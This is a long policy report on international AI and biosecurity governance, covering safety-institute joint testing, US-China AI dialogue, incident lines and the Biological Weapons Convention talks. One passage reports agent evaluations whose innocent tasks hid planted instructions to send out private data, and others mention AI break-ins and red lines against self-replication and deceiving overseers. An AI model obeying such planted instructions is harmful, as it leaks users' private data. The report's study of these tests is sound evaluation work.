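| Subject | How to run a test together | Safeguards in ten languages, and cybersecurity | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Two unnamed agents for leaks and fraud, and two unnamed open models for cybersecurity |
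| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | About 700 prompts in the full language set | 156 leak and fraud tasks per language, and 119 hacking tasks |
| Main scores | None intended as new findings | 85% and 74% of answers acceptable, on average | 46% and 23% of leak and fraud tasks passed, on average |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, they wanted to learn about the process rather than produce new results. Their experts met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers, to see whether different results came from different settings.

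For the language tests, Singapore ran two models on prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Native speakers judged the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, especially against attempts to bypass them. On privacy, however, English did worse than several other languages. An AI judge also graded the answers and disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of those in Japanese and 15% of those in Telugu.

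Even a perfect translation would not have made every score comparable. One prompt assumed that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was still under copyright. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, though in Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. The same answer could therefore help someone break the law in Britain but not in Canada.

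The third exercise tested agents, which can use software tools as well as answer questions. Some tasks asked for something harmful, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction to send out private data. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower pass rates than in the language tests. The researchers think this points to greater safety problems with agents, but they warn that the exercises used different models, risks and amounts of data.

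The scoring also calls for caution. An agent failed if it refused an innocent task and, on some tasks, if it could not operate the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A pass rate of 46% therefore does not mean that the agent did something dangerous the other 54% of the time.

The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so many of the differences between languages may be noise. Each result for leaks and fraud came from a single run. In the cybersecurity part, where testers gave the models ten attempts, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier benchmark on some attempts but not others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to what it could do.

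### Who runs the tests

The institutes did not share control equally. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded each member's documented role and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya translated and judged answers in Kiswahili and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the records do not show it running a model in any exercise. They do not show Canada, a much richer country, running one either, so money alone does not explain the pattern. The records also do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

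How participants share tools and work affects the quality of the results. In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had the Kiswahili speakers who could spot the errors, but Singapore controlled the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network. Two members, Singapore and South Korea, continued on their own. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes their joint test, which used 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, to see whether agents exposed private data when no one was attacking them. Two institutes can organise such a test faster than ten can, but they cover fewer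 languages.

### What the network published in 2026

In February 2026, members published eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, give enough detail for others to repeat a test, and report uncertainty. Few researchers would object to these points, and members left open the harder question of how much to publish when a test reveals a dangerous ability.

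They completed their first best-practice guide at a meeting in Seoul in July. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always grade different models' answers by the same standard, but it does not always require identical prompts. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, using a prompt that suits one model may lead evaluators to underestimate another.

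The guide covers tests that a computer can grade, mostly tests of ability. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of whether AI helps people do something harmful. It would therefore have done little to prevent the summer's break-ins or to settle how much AI helps a novice in a laboratory. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the next guides will focus particularly on agents. Canada contributed a separate paper on disclosure, which recommends being open about methods but withholding sensitive chemical, biological and cybersecurity data.

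Australia has published the guide for its own evaluators, much as members of the Australia Group adopt the group's shared lists as national export controls. Exporters must follow their country's control list, but the guide does not require developers to let anyone test their models.

### Britain loses access to a model

Britain's AI Security Institute built its reputation on testing models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. In 2024 it and the American institute jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported later agreements that gave both institutes access to models from Microsoft, Google and xAI.

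In September 2026 the British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quoted an American official who called this the policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

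The institute had not lost all access, since de Zoete wrote that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The American concern is reasonable, because sharing a model that can break into computer systems is dangerous. But a delay can make a second test much less useful. If the American review takes three weeks and the company releases the model after two, British testers can no longer suggest fixes before the public uses it.

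In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the institute was working with the US government and testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reported that he did not name every model. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so access to a Google model does not show that Britain had regained what it lost. Narayan warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

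Britain coordinated the network and the United States was a fellow member, but membership gave Britain no right to the models. The European Union is in a stronger position because its AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models on the European market, but that power is much less useful for a model that its developer offers only to American organisations.

### Cooperation among middle powers

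Britain had begun looking for other partners before the dispute. In April, ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, wanted to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. She said this would not weaken the relationship with the United States.

According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September, and Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models that month. The call's backers launched it on 21 September during the UN General Assembly, seven weeks before the Paris text. Such a call can show which governments want stronger action, but Canada has no direct authority over the largest American developers. That same week, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist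 scheme".

In October Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security. They plan to develop compatible security standards, share more information about threats, and hold regular technical exchanges on new abilities and testing methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reports no deadlines for these plans. The two governments intend to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States, so they are not trying to bypass the US government.

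Joint testing could give developers a practical reason to cooperate. If eight governments each wanted two weeks to test a new model, a company might spend 16 weeks of staff time helping them, but a single test that all eight accepted would take far less. The governments would have to trust one another's testers, and the network's work on common methods could help with that.

An informal network would not help if a developer or the US government refused to cooperate. The Australia Group could act because its members had legal authority over the companies that made the goods. Most middle powers buy their frontier AI from abroad, so their main leverage is access to their markets. Each could pass a law that makes independent testing a condition of sale. If one small country did this alone, it might have to wait longer for new models, but staying out of a dozen countries at once would cost a developer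 much more.

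## Dialogue between rival states

China belongs to neither the Australia Group nor the network of AI testing institutes, so the United States and China can settle little through either. When governments distrust each other too much to negotiate, private citizens sometimes talk first. In a Track 2 dialogue, experts from rival states meet without speaking officially for their governments. If officials also attend in a private capacity, the meeting is called a Track 1.5 dialogue.

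### How unofficial talks work

A university or research institute on each side usually hosts the dialogue, often with foundation funding. The hosts look for people who know the subject and whom officials at home will listen to, such as retired generals, former diplomats and senior scientists. It can be hard to find both qualities in one person. A former minister can get a proposal to the right officials but may defend old policy out of habit, while an independent critic may have better ideas but lack access to those officials.

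Many groups follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else was there. A retired general can then admit a weakness in his own side's plans without being publicly named. But outsiders can't tell whether a reported concession came from someone with influence.

The same people normally meet several times. They compare what each side means by a term such as "loss of control", try out proposals on one another and draft a joint paper. Its wording tends to get broader with each objection. Participants also brief officials at home, who may give them questions for the next meeting. These briefings often matter more than the paper, but historians can rarely trace them.

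The best-known precedent concerns missile defence. In 1964 two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, spoke at a conference of the Pugwash movement, which had brought Western and Soviet scientists together since 1957. They argued that defences against nuclear missiles would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overcome them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still defended such systems when he met President Johnson in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting them. The scientists probably helped to change Soviet thinking. The cost of the systems also gave both governments a reason to limit them, so nobody can say how much the scientists contributed.

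Private participants can suggest an idea and drop it the next day, whereas the other side may treat a diplomat's remark as an offer. Private participants can also keep meeting after governments have broken off contact, and occasionally they can test an idea in practice. In 1986, while the American and Soviet governments disagreed about whether anyone could verify a nuclear test ban, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site.

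Participants cannot change a law, spend public money or give orders to an army, so their agreement binds no one. Governments tolerate the talks partly because they can disown any agreement that results.

### Red lines from AI scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023. The conveners were Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Most participants are Chinese and Western computer scientists, and some are governance experts. They have issued a statement after each meeting.

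| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should cross five "red lines" |
| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare for AI emergencies together, and developers should show that their models are safe |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Governments should agree on red lines that others can verify |

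The Beijing list is the most specific. It would forbid AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help, seeking power, substantially helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or deceiving the people who oversee them. Scientists from rival countries agreed on all five prohibitions but set no measurable thresholds. The summer's break-ins came close to violating the one on cyberattacks, and whether they did depends on what counts as serious harm.

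It is hard to show that governments have adopted the scientists' ideas. Two months after the Beijing meeting, 27 countries and the European Union named some of the same dangers at the Seoul AI summit, including models that help with biological weapons or copy themselves. China did not sign that statement. Some companies had also listed these dangers in their safety policies before the scientists met, so the ministers may have taken them from those policies. The scientists may have more influence through their official roles than through their statements, since Bengio now leads two official assessments of AI.

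Agreement on the dangers of AI has not produced agreement on how fast to develop it. At a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, Chinese experts rejected American executives' calls for a slowdown but favoured working with the United States on safety, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, put development first. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. This suggests that American negotiators have better prospects with a proposal on incident reports than with one on a pause.

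### INHR's route into the treaty meetings

The second AI case is a dialogue run by INHR, a non-profit with offices in the United States and Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Participants include retired generals, diplomats and company staff from 13 countries, including China, Russia, India and the United States. The dialogue began with military questions and still mostly covers the safety of military AI, but in May 2024 the participants convened a working group on AI and biology.

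The group met in Thailand, in the United States and online, and then consulted experts at conferences in Geneva and Shanghai during 2025. That December, INHR published 20 recommendations, including the one on DNA screening. INHR wants governments to test both general and biological models, but without making a dangerous organism in a laboratory to prove that a model's design works. It also wants each government to name one technical contact for other governments. INHR is more cautious about open models, asking governments only to consider when regulation might be appropriate.

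Fourteen organisations endorsed the text, but their endorsement did not commit everyone in the talks. Members of the working group took part as individuals, and INHR warns that the recommendations do not necessarily reflect all their views. Experts from the Washington think tank helped draft the text, but the think tank never endorses such texts as an institution.

The United Nations disarmament office hosts the document on its meetings website, and member states of the Biological Weapons Convention met in Geneva the month it was published, so delegates could read it alongside official papers. But a private group cannot submit a text for decision there, so a government would have to adopt the recommendations as its own. There is no public sign that any government has credited INHR with a change of policy. The American screening policy of November 2026 resembles one of INHR's recommendations,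 but the US government had attached screening conditions to research funds since 2024.

### The Tianjin guidelines

A set of guidelines for biologists got further. In 2016, China and Pakistan proposed a code of conduct for scientists to the convention's members. Tianjin University later worked on a new text with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide association of science academies. Scientists from about 20 countries contributed, and the text became the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists in 2021.

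Under the ten principles of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, scientists should consider how others might misuse their work at every stage from planning to publication, and institutions should provide training and oversight. Each university or academy can turn the principles into its own code. This flexibility made agreement easier, because a laboratory in Tianjin and one in Baltimore could follow the same principle under different national rules. It also lets an institution adopt the guidelines and change very little.

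The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in July 2021, and the World Health Organization referred to them in its 2022 guidance on responsible life science. China and other supporters then asked the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse them at the review conference late that year. The conference decides by consensus, and its final document contained no endorsement. China's sponsorship had brought the guidelines before the conference, but it may also have led some governments to see them as a Chinese project.

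Scientific bodies could use the guidelines without the states' permission, so the work was not wasted. The Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres also stayed in contact, and both endorsed INHR's recommendations four years later.

### From unofficial talks to an official channel

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised talks on AI between their governments, which took place in Switzerland in 2024. American delegates wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap".

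In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Experts from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had been discussing AI and national security since 2019, which may have helped make the agreement possible. The new Trump administration then showed little interest in continuing the dialogue. The Los Angeles Times reports that this changed in the spring of 2026 because the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

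The United States and China held their first AI exchange under Trump in September, as part of trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later the presidents announced a regular dialogue and a separate line for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly.

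| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident line | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing's text keeps the ordinary term. The difference does little harm if both terms refer to the same systems. It would matter if one government later argued that an incident did not count because it involved an ordinary AI model rather than "super intelligence".

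Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's words as a general call to keep AI under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

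It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so Washington could count the presidents' conversation there as that exchange. But five days after the summit, Abiri (2026) in Caixin still described the next round as due that month. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave the date as 27 November. By 4 December there was no clear public confirmation that officials had met that day or postponed the meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

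### What an incident line needs

Public statements on the eve of the Shenzhen summit still did not specify who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Both ends of a line need named people who are available at any hour, understand the technology and can reach someone with authority. Without them, a warning sent overnight may not reach a decision-maker until morning.

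Both sides must also agree on what triggers a call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold could overwhelm the staff with minor alerts, while a high one would delay the call until after the harm had occurred.

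Chinese negotiators seem to see the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what the two sides should settle: which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. Its sources included participants in Track 2 talks and someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, so unofficial ideas may also be reaching the official agenda.

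Even a well-staffed line is useful only if the steps before the call work. Suppose that after an accident the developer has a 50% chance of recognising its own model within a day, an 80% chance of then telling its government, the government has a 60% chance of deciding to warn the other side, and there is a 90% chance that someone there answers. The chance that the warning gets through is about 22% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9). Guaranteeing an answer would raise it only to 24%, while increasing the chance of recognition to 90% would raise it to 39%. Triolo told VOA that both countries first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Without them, a government may learn about its own companies' accidents from the press, as the European Commission did in some of the summer's cases.

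Regular practice reveals faults before a crisis does. After Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, operators exchanged test messages every hour. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh studied 24 countries' preparations for AI risks and found that the lack of cross-border exercises was among the clearest gaps. American and Chinese teams could rehearse with an invented case, so that neither would have to reveal a real weakness.

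Finally, an incident line works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic coast, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often withheld contact when it is angry, which is when an incident line would be most useful. The governments could reduce this danger by having technical staff handle alerts routinely, so that answering does not look like a political concession.

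The recipient also has to believe the message, even though a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident too. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how either government would reassure the other. A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything and includes technical records that the victim can compare with its own. But those records may reveal how a company's model works, so the two sides need rules for handling them.

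### Leaks, delay and borrowed credibility

Critics worry first that talks will teach a rival something useful. Bessent expects the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but a test that reveals a dangerous ability can also help a developer improve it. Still, a country can benefit when its rival's technology is safer. In the early 1960s, American officials let Moscow know about the coded locks on US nuclear weapons because they wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too. AI negotiators can likewise share ways to contain an agent or report an accident while keeping test questions and model designs secret.

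The case for sharing is stronger when neither government controls the danger. Goldsmith (2026) argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that openly available biological models threaten every country, and that Washington should not rule out exchanging intelligence about them with China. He does not say what intelligence Washington should withhold. A warning that names a dangerous model or method could help a hostile recipient as much as a friendly one, so the first exchanges should probably cover protective measures such as DNA screening.

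Another worry is that a government will use talks to delay restrictions. Events in the autumn of 2026 are some evidence against this, at least on the American side. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. Chinese ministries objected, but the summit went ahead. Delay is a greater danger if officials postpone domestic rules because an international agreement seems close. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, so neither country has a good reason to wait for one.

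The objection about credibility is harder to dismiss. An insincere government can cite its participation as proof that it cares about safety, and respected foreigners can make its position look like expert consensus. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and foreign experts for a China-based organisation, calls for a system centred on the United Nations, criticises "technological blockades" and adopts Beijing's slogan about a community with a shared future for humankind. These views may be sincere, but they closely match Chinese foreign policy.

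Foreign experts who stay away avoid lending their names but lose the chance to question Chinese scientists and officials. Those who attend can protect themselves by insisting on a right to publish dissent and refusing to sign political passages they do not support. Governments can ask for small actions that outsiders can see. Neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding on military AI, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Both governments could easily name the staff of the incident line and announce a first joint drill, so a refusal would be informative.

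## Treaties and United Nations bodies

Two governments can set up an incident line, but an engineered outbreak or a runaway AI agent could harm people in any country. Treaties and United Nations bodies bring nearly all governments into the same process. They can make a promise legally binding and keep it in force when leaders change, but many let any one member block a decision.

### What a formal body adds

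A treaty turns a policy into a legal duty. A state that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) cannot claim that making such weapons is its own business, and the treaty gives the other parties the right to complain.

A treaty can have almost universal membership. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, counts 190 parties to the BWC after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. By comparison, the Australia Group has 42 member countries. Broad membership leaves fewer countries where someone could legally do what the treaty bans, although some parties have never passed adequate domestic laws to implement the ban.

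Treaties also last. A party can leave the BWC, but it must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council. By contrast, within four months of taking office, Donald Trump ordered his predecessor's rules on DNA screening replaced.

### What consensus costs

In the earlier example, where each of 190 states has an independent 1% chance of blocking a text, the text passes about 15% of the time. If each state's chance were halved to 0.5%, the text would still pass only about 39% of the time. Under a two-thirds vote, objections this rare would almost never block the text, because more than 60 states would have to object at once.

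In practice, governments do not make veto decisions independently. They follow allies, negotiate in regional groups and object for reasons of national interest that a better argument will not remove. Most states have almost no wish to block a given text, while a few have strong reasons to. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, only Iran and Russia had raised objections in the sessions before August 2026. Their ministers met a week before that month's session and agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC.

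Suppose that only two states might object to a text and that each has a 40% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the text passes 36% of the time. If they always act together, it passes 60% of the time, because the chair faces one possible objection instead of two. But an alliance can also make a veto easier to sustain, since neither government has to object alone.

Consensus also has a cost that no count of vetoes reveals. Drafters who expect an objection weaken the text before anyone raises it.

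The case for consensus is that a majority can write a rule quickly but can't make unwilling states sign it, so the rule may not restrain the states that matter most. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Consensus is harder to defend for routine decisions, such as meeting dates or the choice of experts, which can work without every government's cooperation.

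### A ban without inspectors

The BWC, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, acquire, transfer or stockpile biological and toxin weapons. Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025) says the convention also "effectively prohibits" their use, although the explicit ban on use is in the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

The ban in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention depends on purpose. States may not keep biological agents of types or in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban therefore covers an organism that an AI model designs next year, even though nobody could have listed it when the treaty was written. Relying on purpose also makes violations hard to prove, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment and sometimes the same microbe.

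The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. After joining, the Soviet Union, one of the three states responsible for the treaty's safekeeping, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military cause until 1992.

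A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia was the first to make such a complaint, in 2022, about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, and the Council did not investigate. Since 1987, parties have also promised to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many never file one, and nobody checks the reports that are filed.

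A support unit of about four people in Geneva runs the meetings and collects the reports. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would have the unit build a training programme, improve the electronic reporting system, run a network of helpers and maintain a platform for voluntary transparency measures. Several of these tasks would rely on voluntary contributions. Without reliable funding, the new duties may only add to the workload of the same few people.

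Even so, the treaty has probably made a difference. CBW Events credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators feared. Military doubts about the weapons' usefulness must also have helped. No government now openly claims a right to have them, so a violator has to hide its programme from its scientists' colleagues as well as foreign spies.

### The protocol that collapsed in 2001

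In 1995, states began negotiating a legally binding protocol to close the inspection gap. The chair's 2001 draft would have required parties to declare their most relevant facilities, such as biodefence laboratories and large vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some of these facilities and investigated serious accusations.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said further changes could not fix it. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch or deter a determined cheat, because a state could hide a weapons programme among ordinary laboratories. He also said visits could expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The United States also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls.

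Supporters replied that declarations and visits would make cheating harder, even without proving every state innocent, and that a false declaration would give other governments something specific to challenge. Secrets could be protected through "managed access", already used in chemical inspections, which lets the host cover equipment or limit what visitors see. Critics added that American negotiators had themselves pressed for fewer and weaker visits, then cited the text's weakness as a reason to reject it.

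The disagreement is partly about whether weak inspections help or mislead. If each visit had a 10% chance of exposing a hidden programme, five independent visits would expose it about 41% of the time. But if the same concealment defeats every visit, the fifth adds almost nothing, and the state can cite five clean reports as proof of innocence. The American doubts about detection were reasonable, but they supported making modest claims about the protocol more than they supported having no visits. The concern about trade secrets was stronger in biology than in bulk chemicals, since a stolen microbial strain can be worth more than the facility that grows it.

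The consensus rule stopped the talks once the United States withdrew its support. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) points out that several delegations wanted to continue and could have done so without that rule. A protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry, but it could still have covered many other countries. States never formally cancelled the negotiators' mandate, and the decision that founded the Working Group 21 years later explicitly says that it does not replace that mandate.

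### Four years of drafting

States created the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention at their review conference in 2022. They gave it 15 days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. Its seven topics include peaceful cooperation, scientific developments, verification and finance. It can only recommend measures, and it must adopt its final report by consensus.

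| Session | State of the report |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | No final report adopted |
| December 2025 | No final report adopted; about half the draft formally agreed |
| February 2026 | Agreed share, formal or informal, rises from about 60% to 75% |
| August 2026 | Agreed share, formal or informal, reaches 93.5% |
| 7–11 December 2026 | Last scheduled session |

In December 2025 the plenary had reached only page 21 of a 29-page draft when time ran out. Guthrie complained that Iran had repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation agreed with it. States added a session in February but took the days from the one planned for August, so the Group gained no time.

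Colours show how far text has been agreed in the negotiations. Delegates first discuss wording in informal consultations, and the chair marks in yellow the text they accept. If the formal plenary also accepts it, the marking changes to green. Disputed text stays uncoloured, with competing proposals in square brackets.

On the first day in August, some delegations refused to confirm in plenary what they had accepted informally, starting with the first yellow paragraph. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, asked what the point of the informal meetings had been. He closed the session early and told delegates to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. Over the rest of the week he moved most of the work into small groups on separate issues. Progress was faster, but some delegations had only one person and could not follow all the groups.

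Even green text is provisional, because delegations accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will later accept the whole report. If they don't, none of the text binds anyone. This protects package deals, but it makes the 93.5% figure less encouraging than it looks. The chair had warned in February that the remaining passages might be the hardest.

For example, governments disagreed over which verb to use for the Tianjin guidelines for scientists, which the 2022 conference had declined to endorse. In the October 2025 draft, states would "welcome" the guidelines. By August 2026 the verb was "acknowledge", and China said it could not accept a weaker one. Iran preferred "take note", and the United States wanted to delete the sentence. None of these versions would require scientists to change their behavior, but each government was defending a view of China's role.

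### What is settled and what is not

The most developed part of the package is a mechanism for scientific advice. All parties could join an open Review Group, and a smaller Reporting Committee would do the technical work. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes this as a compromise between broad participation and focus. In August, delegates agreed that the Review Group would report every year and give each five-yearly review conference a compilation. They also agreed that time-limited groups could study particular subjects, and they settled how to replace committee members who leave.

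The experts would serve in a personal capacity. Delegates had not settled what should happen if an expert hides a conflict of interest, or whether the new bodies must decide by consensus. The second question matters more, because a consensus rule could let a single government block an inconvenient scientific finding, just as it can block a treaty text. At a meeting UNIDIR helped organise, speakers with experience of other scientific boards suggested recording dissent in the report instead.

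A second mechanism would fund peaceful cooperation, which poorer countries want in return for new duties. States first considered compulsory contributions, then moved to voluntary ones to win agreement. In August only the United States resisted letting bodies that are not parties to the treaty, such as the EU, contribute. The Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute separately if the EU could not. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes a related argument over whether large donors should be allowed to observe the fund's steering group, and whether that would give them too much influence.

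The dispute over the Australia Group's export controls is also part of the treaty talks. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint on the treaty's clause on peaceful cooperation, notes that without a protocol each state decides what that clause requires. Importing countries want a way to challenge a refused export licence, while exporting countries insist on having the final decision. In August, delegates agreed a paragraph on restrictions that recalled what earlier conferences had said, which let both sides keep their existing interpretations. One of its sub-paragraphs was still not settled.

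Some states say that every verification measure must be legally binding, while others would accept a mix of binding and voluntary measures. Delegates have nearly agreed on a list of topics for a new working group. The agreement would put verification back on the agenda after 25 years, but it would only provide for more talks, not inspections.

The last session opens on 7 December with five working days left. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Some delegates were already privately wondering whether another forum might work better, and Guthrie thought the Geneva Protocol was an obvious choice. States will hold their annual meeting on 14–16 December and a review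 conference in 2027. If that conference only starts a new process, its results may have to wait until the next review conference in 2032.

### Could AI check the treaty?

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how the system would work. SIPRI reports that American diplomats later encouraged other countries to join the initiative.

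Such a system might search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of activity that do not fit what a country has declared. UNIDIR describes early research in Hamburg on a model for use inside factories, which learns the normal characteristics of a bacterial strain in a production process. It would flag the possible substitution of a harmful strain without revealing the company's confidential methods. Another team, from King's College London and the non-profit VERTIC, has mapped the steps from obtaining an agent to making a weapon and asked which steps an outsider could observe. The yearly reports that states already exchange did not capture all of them.

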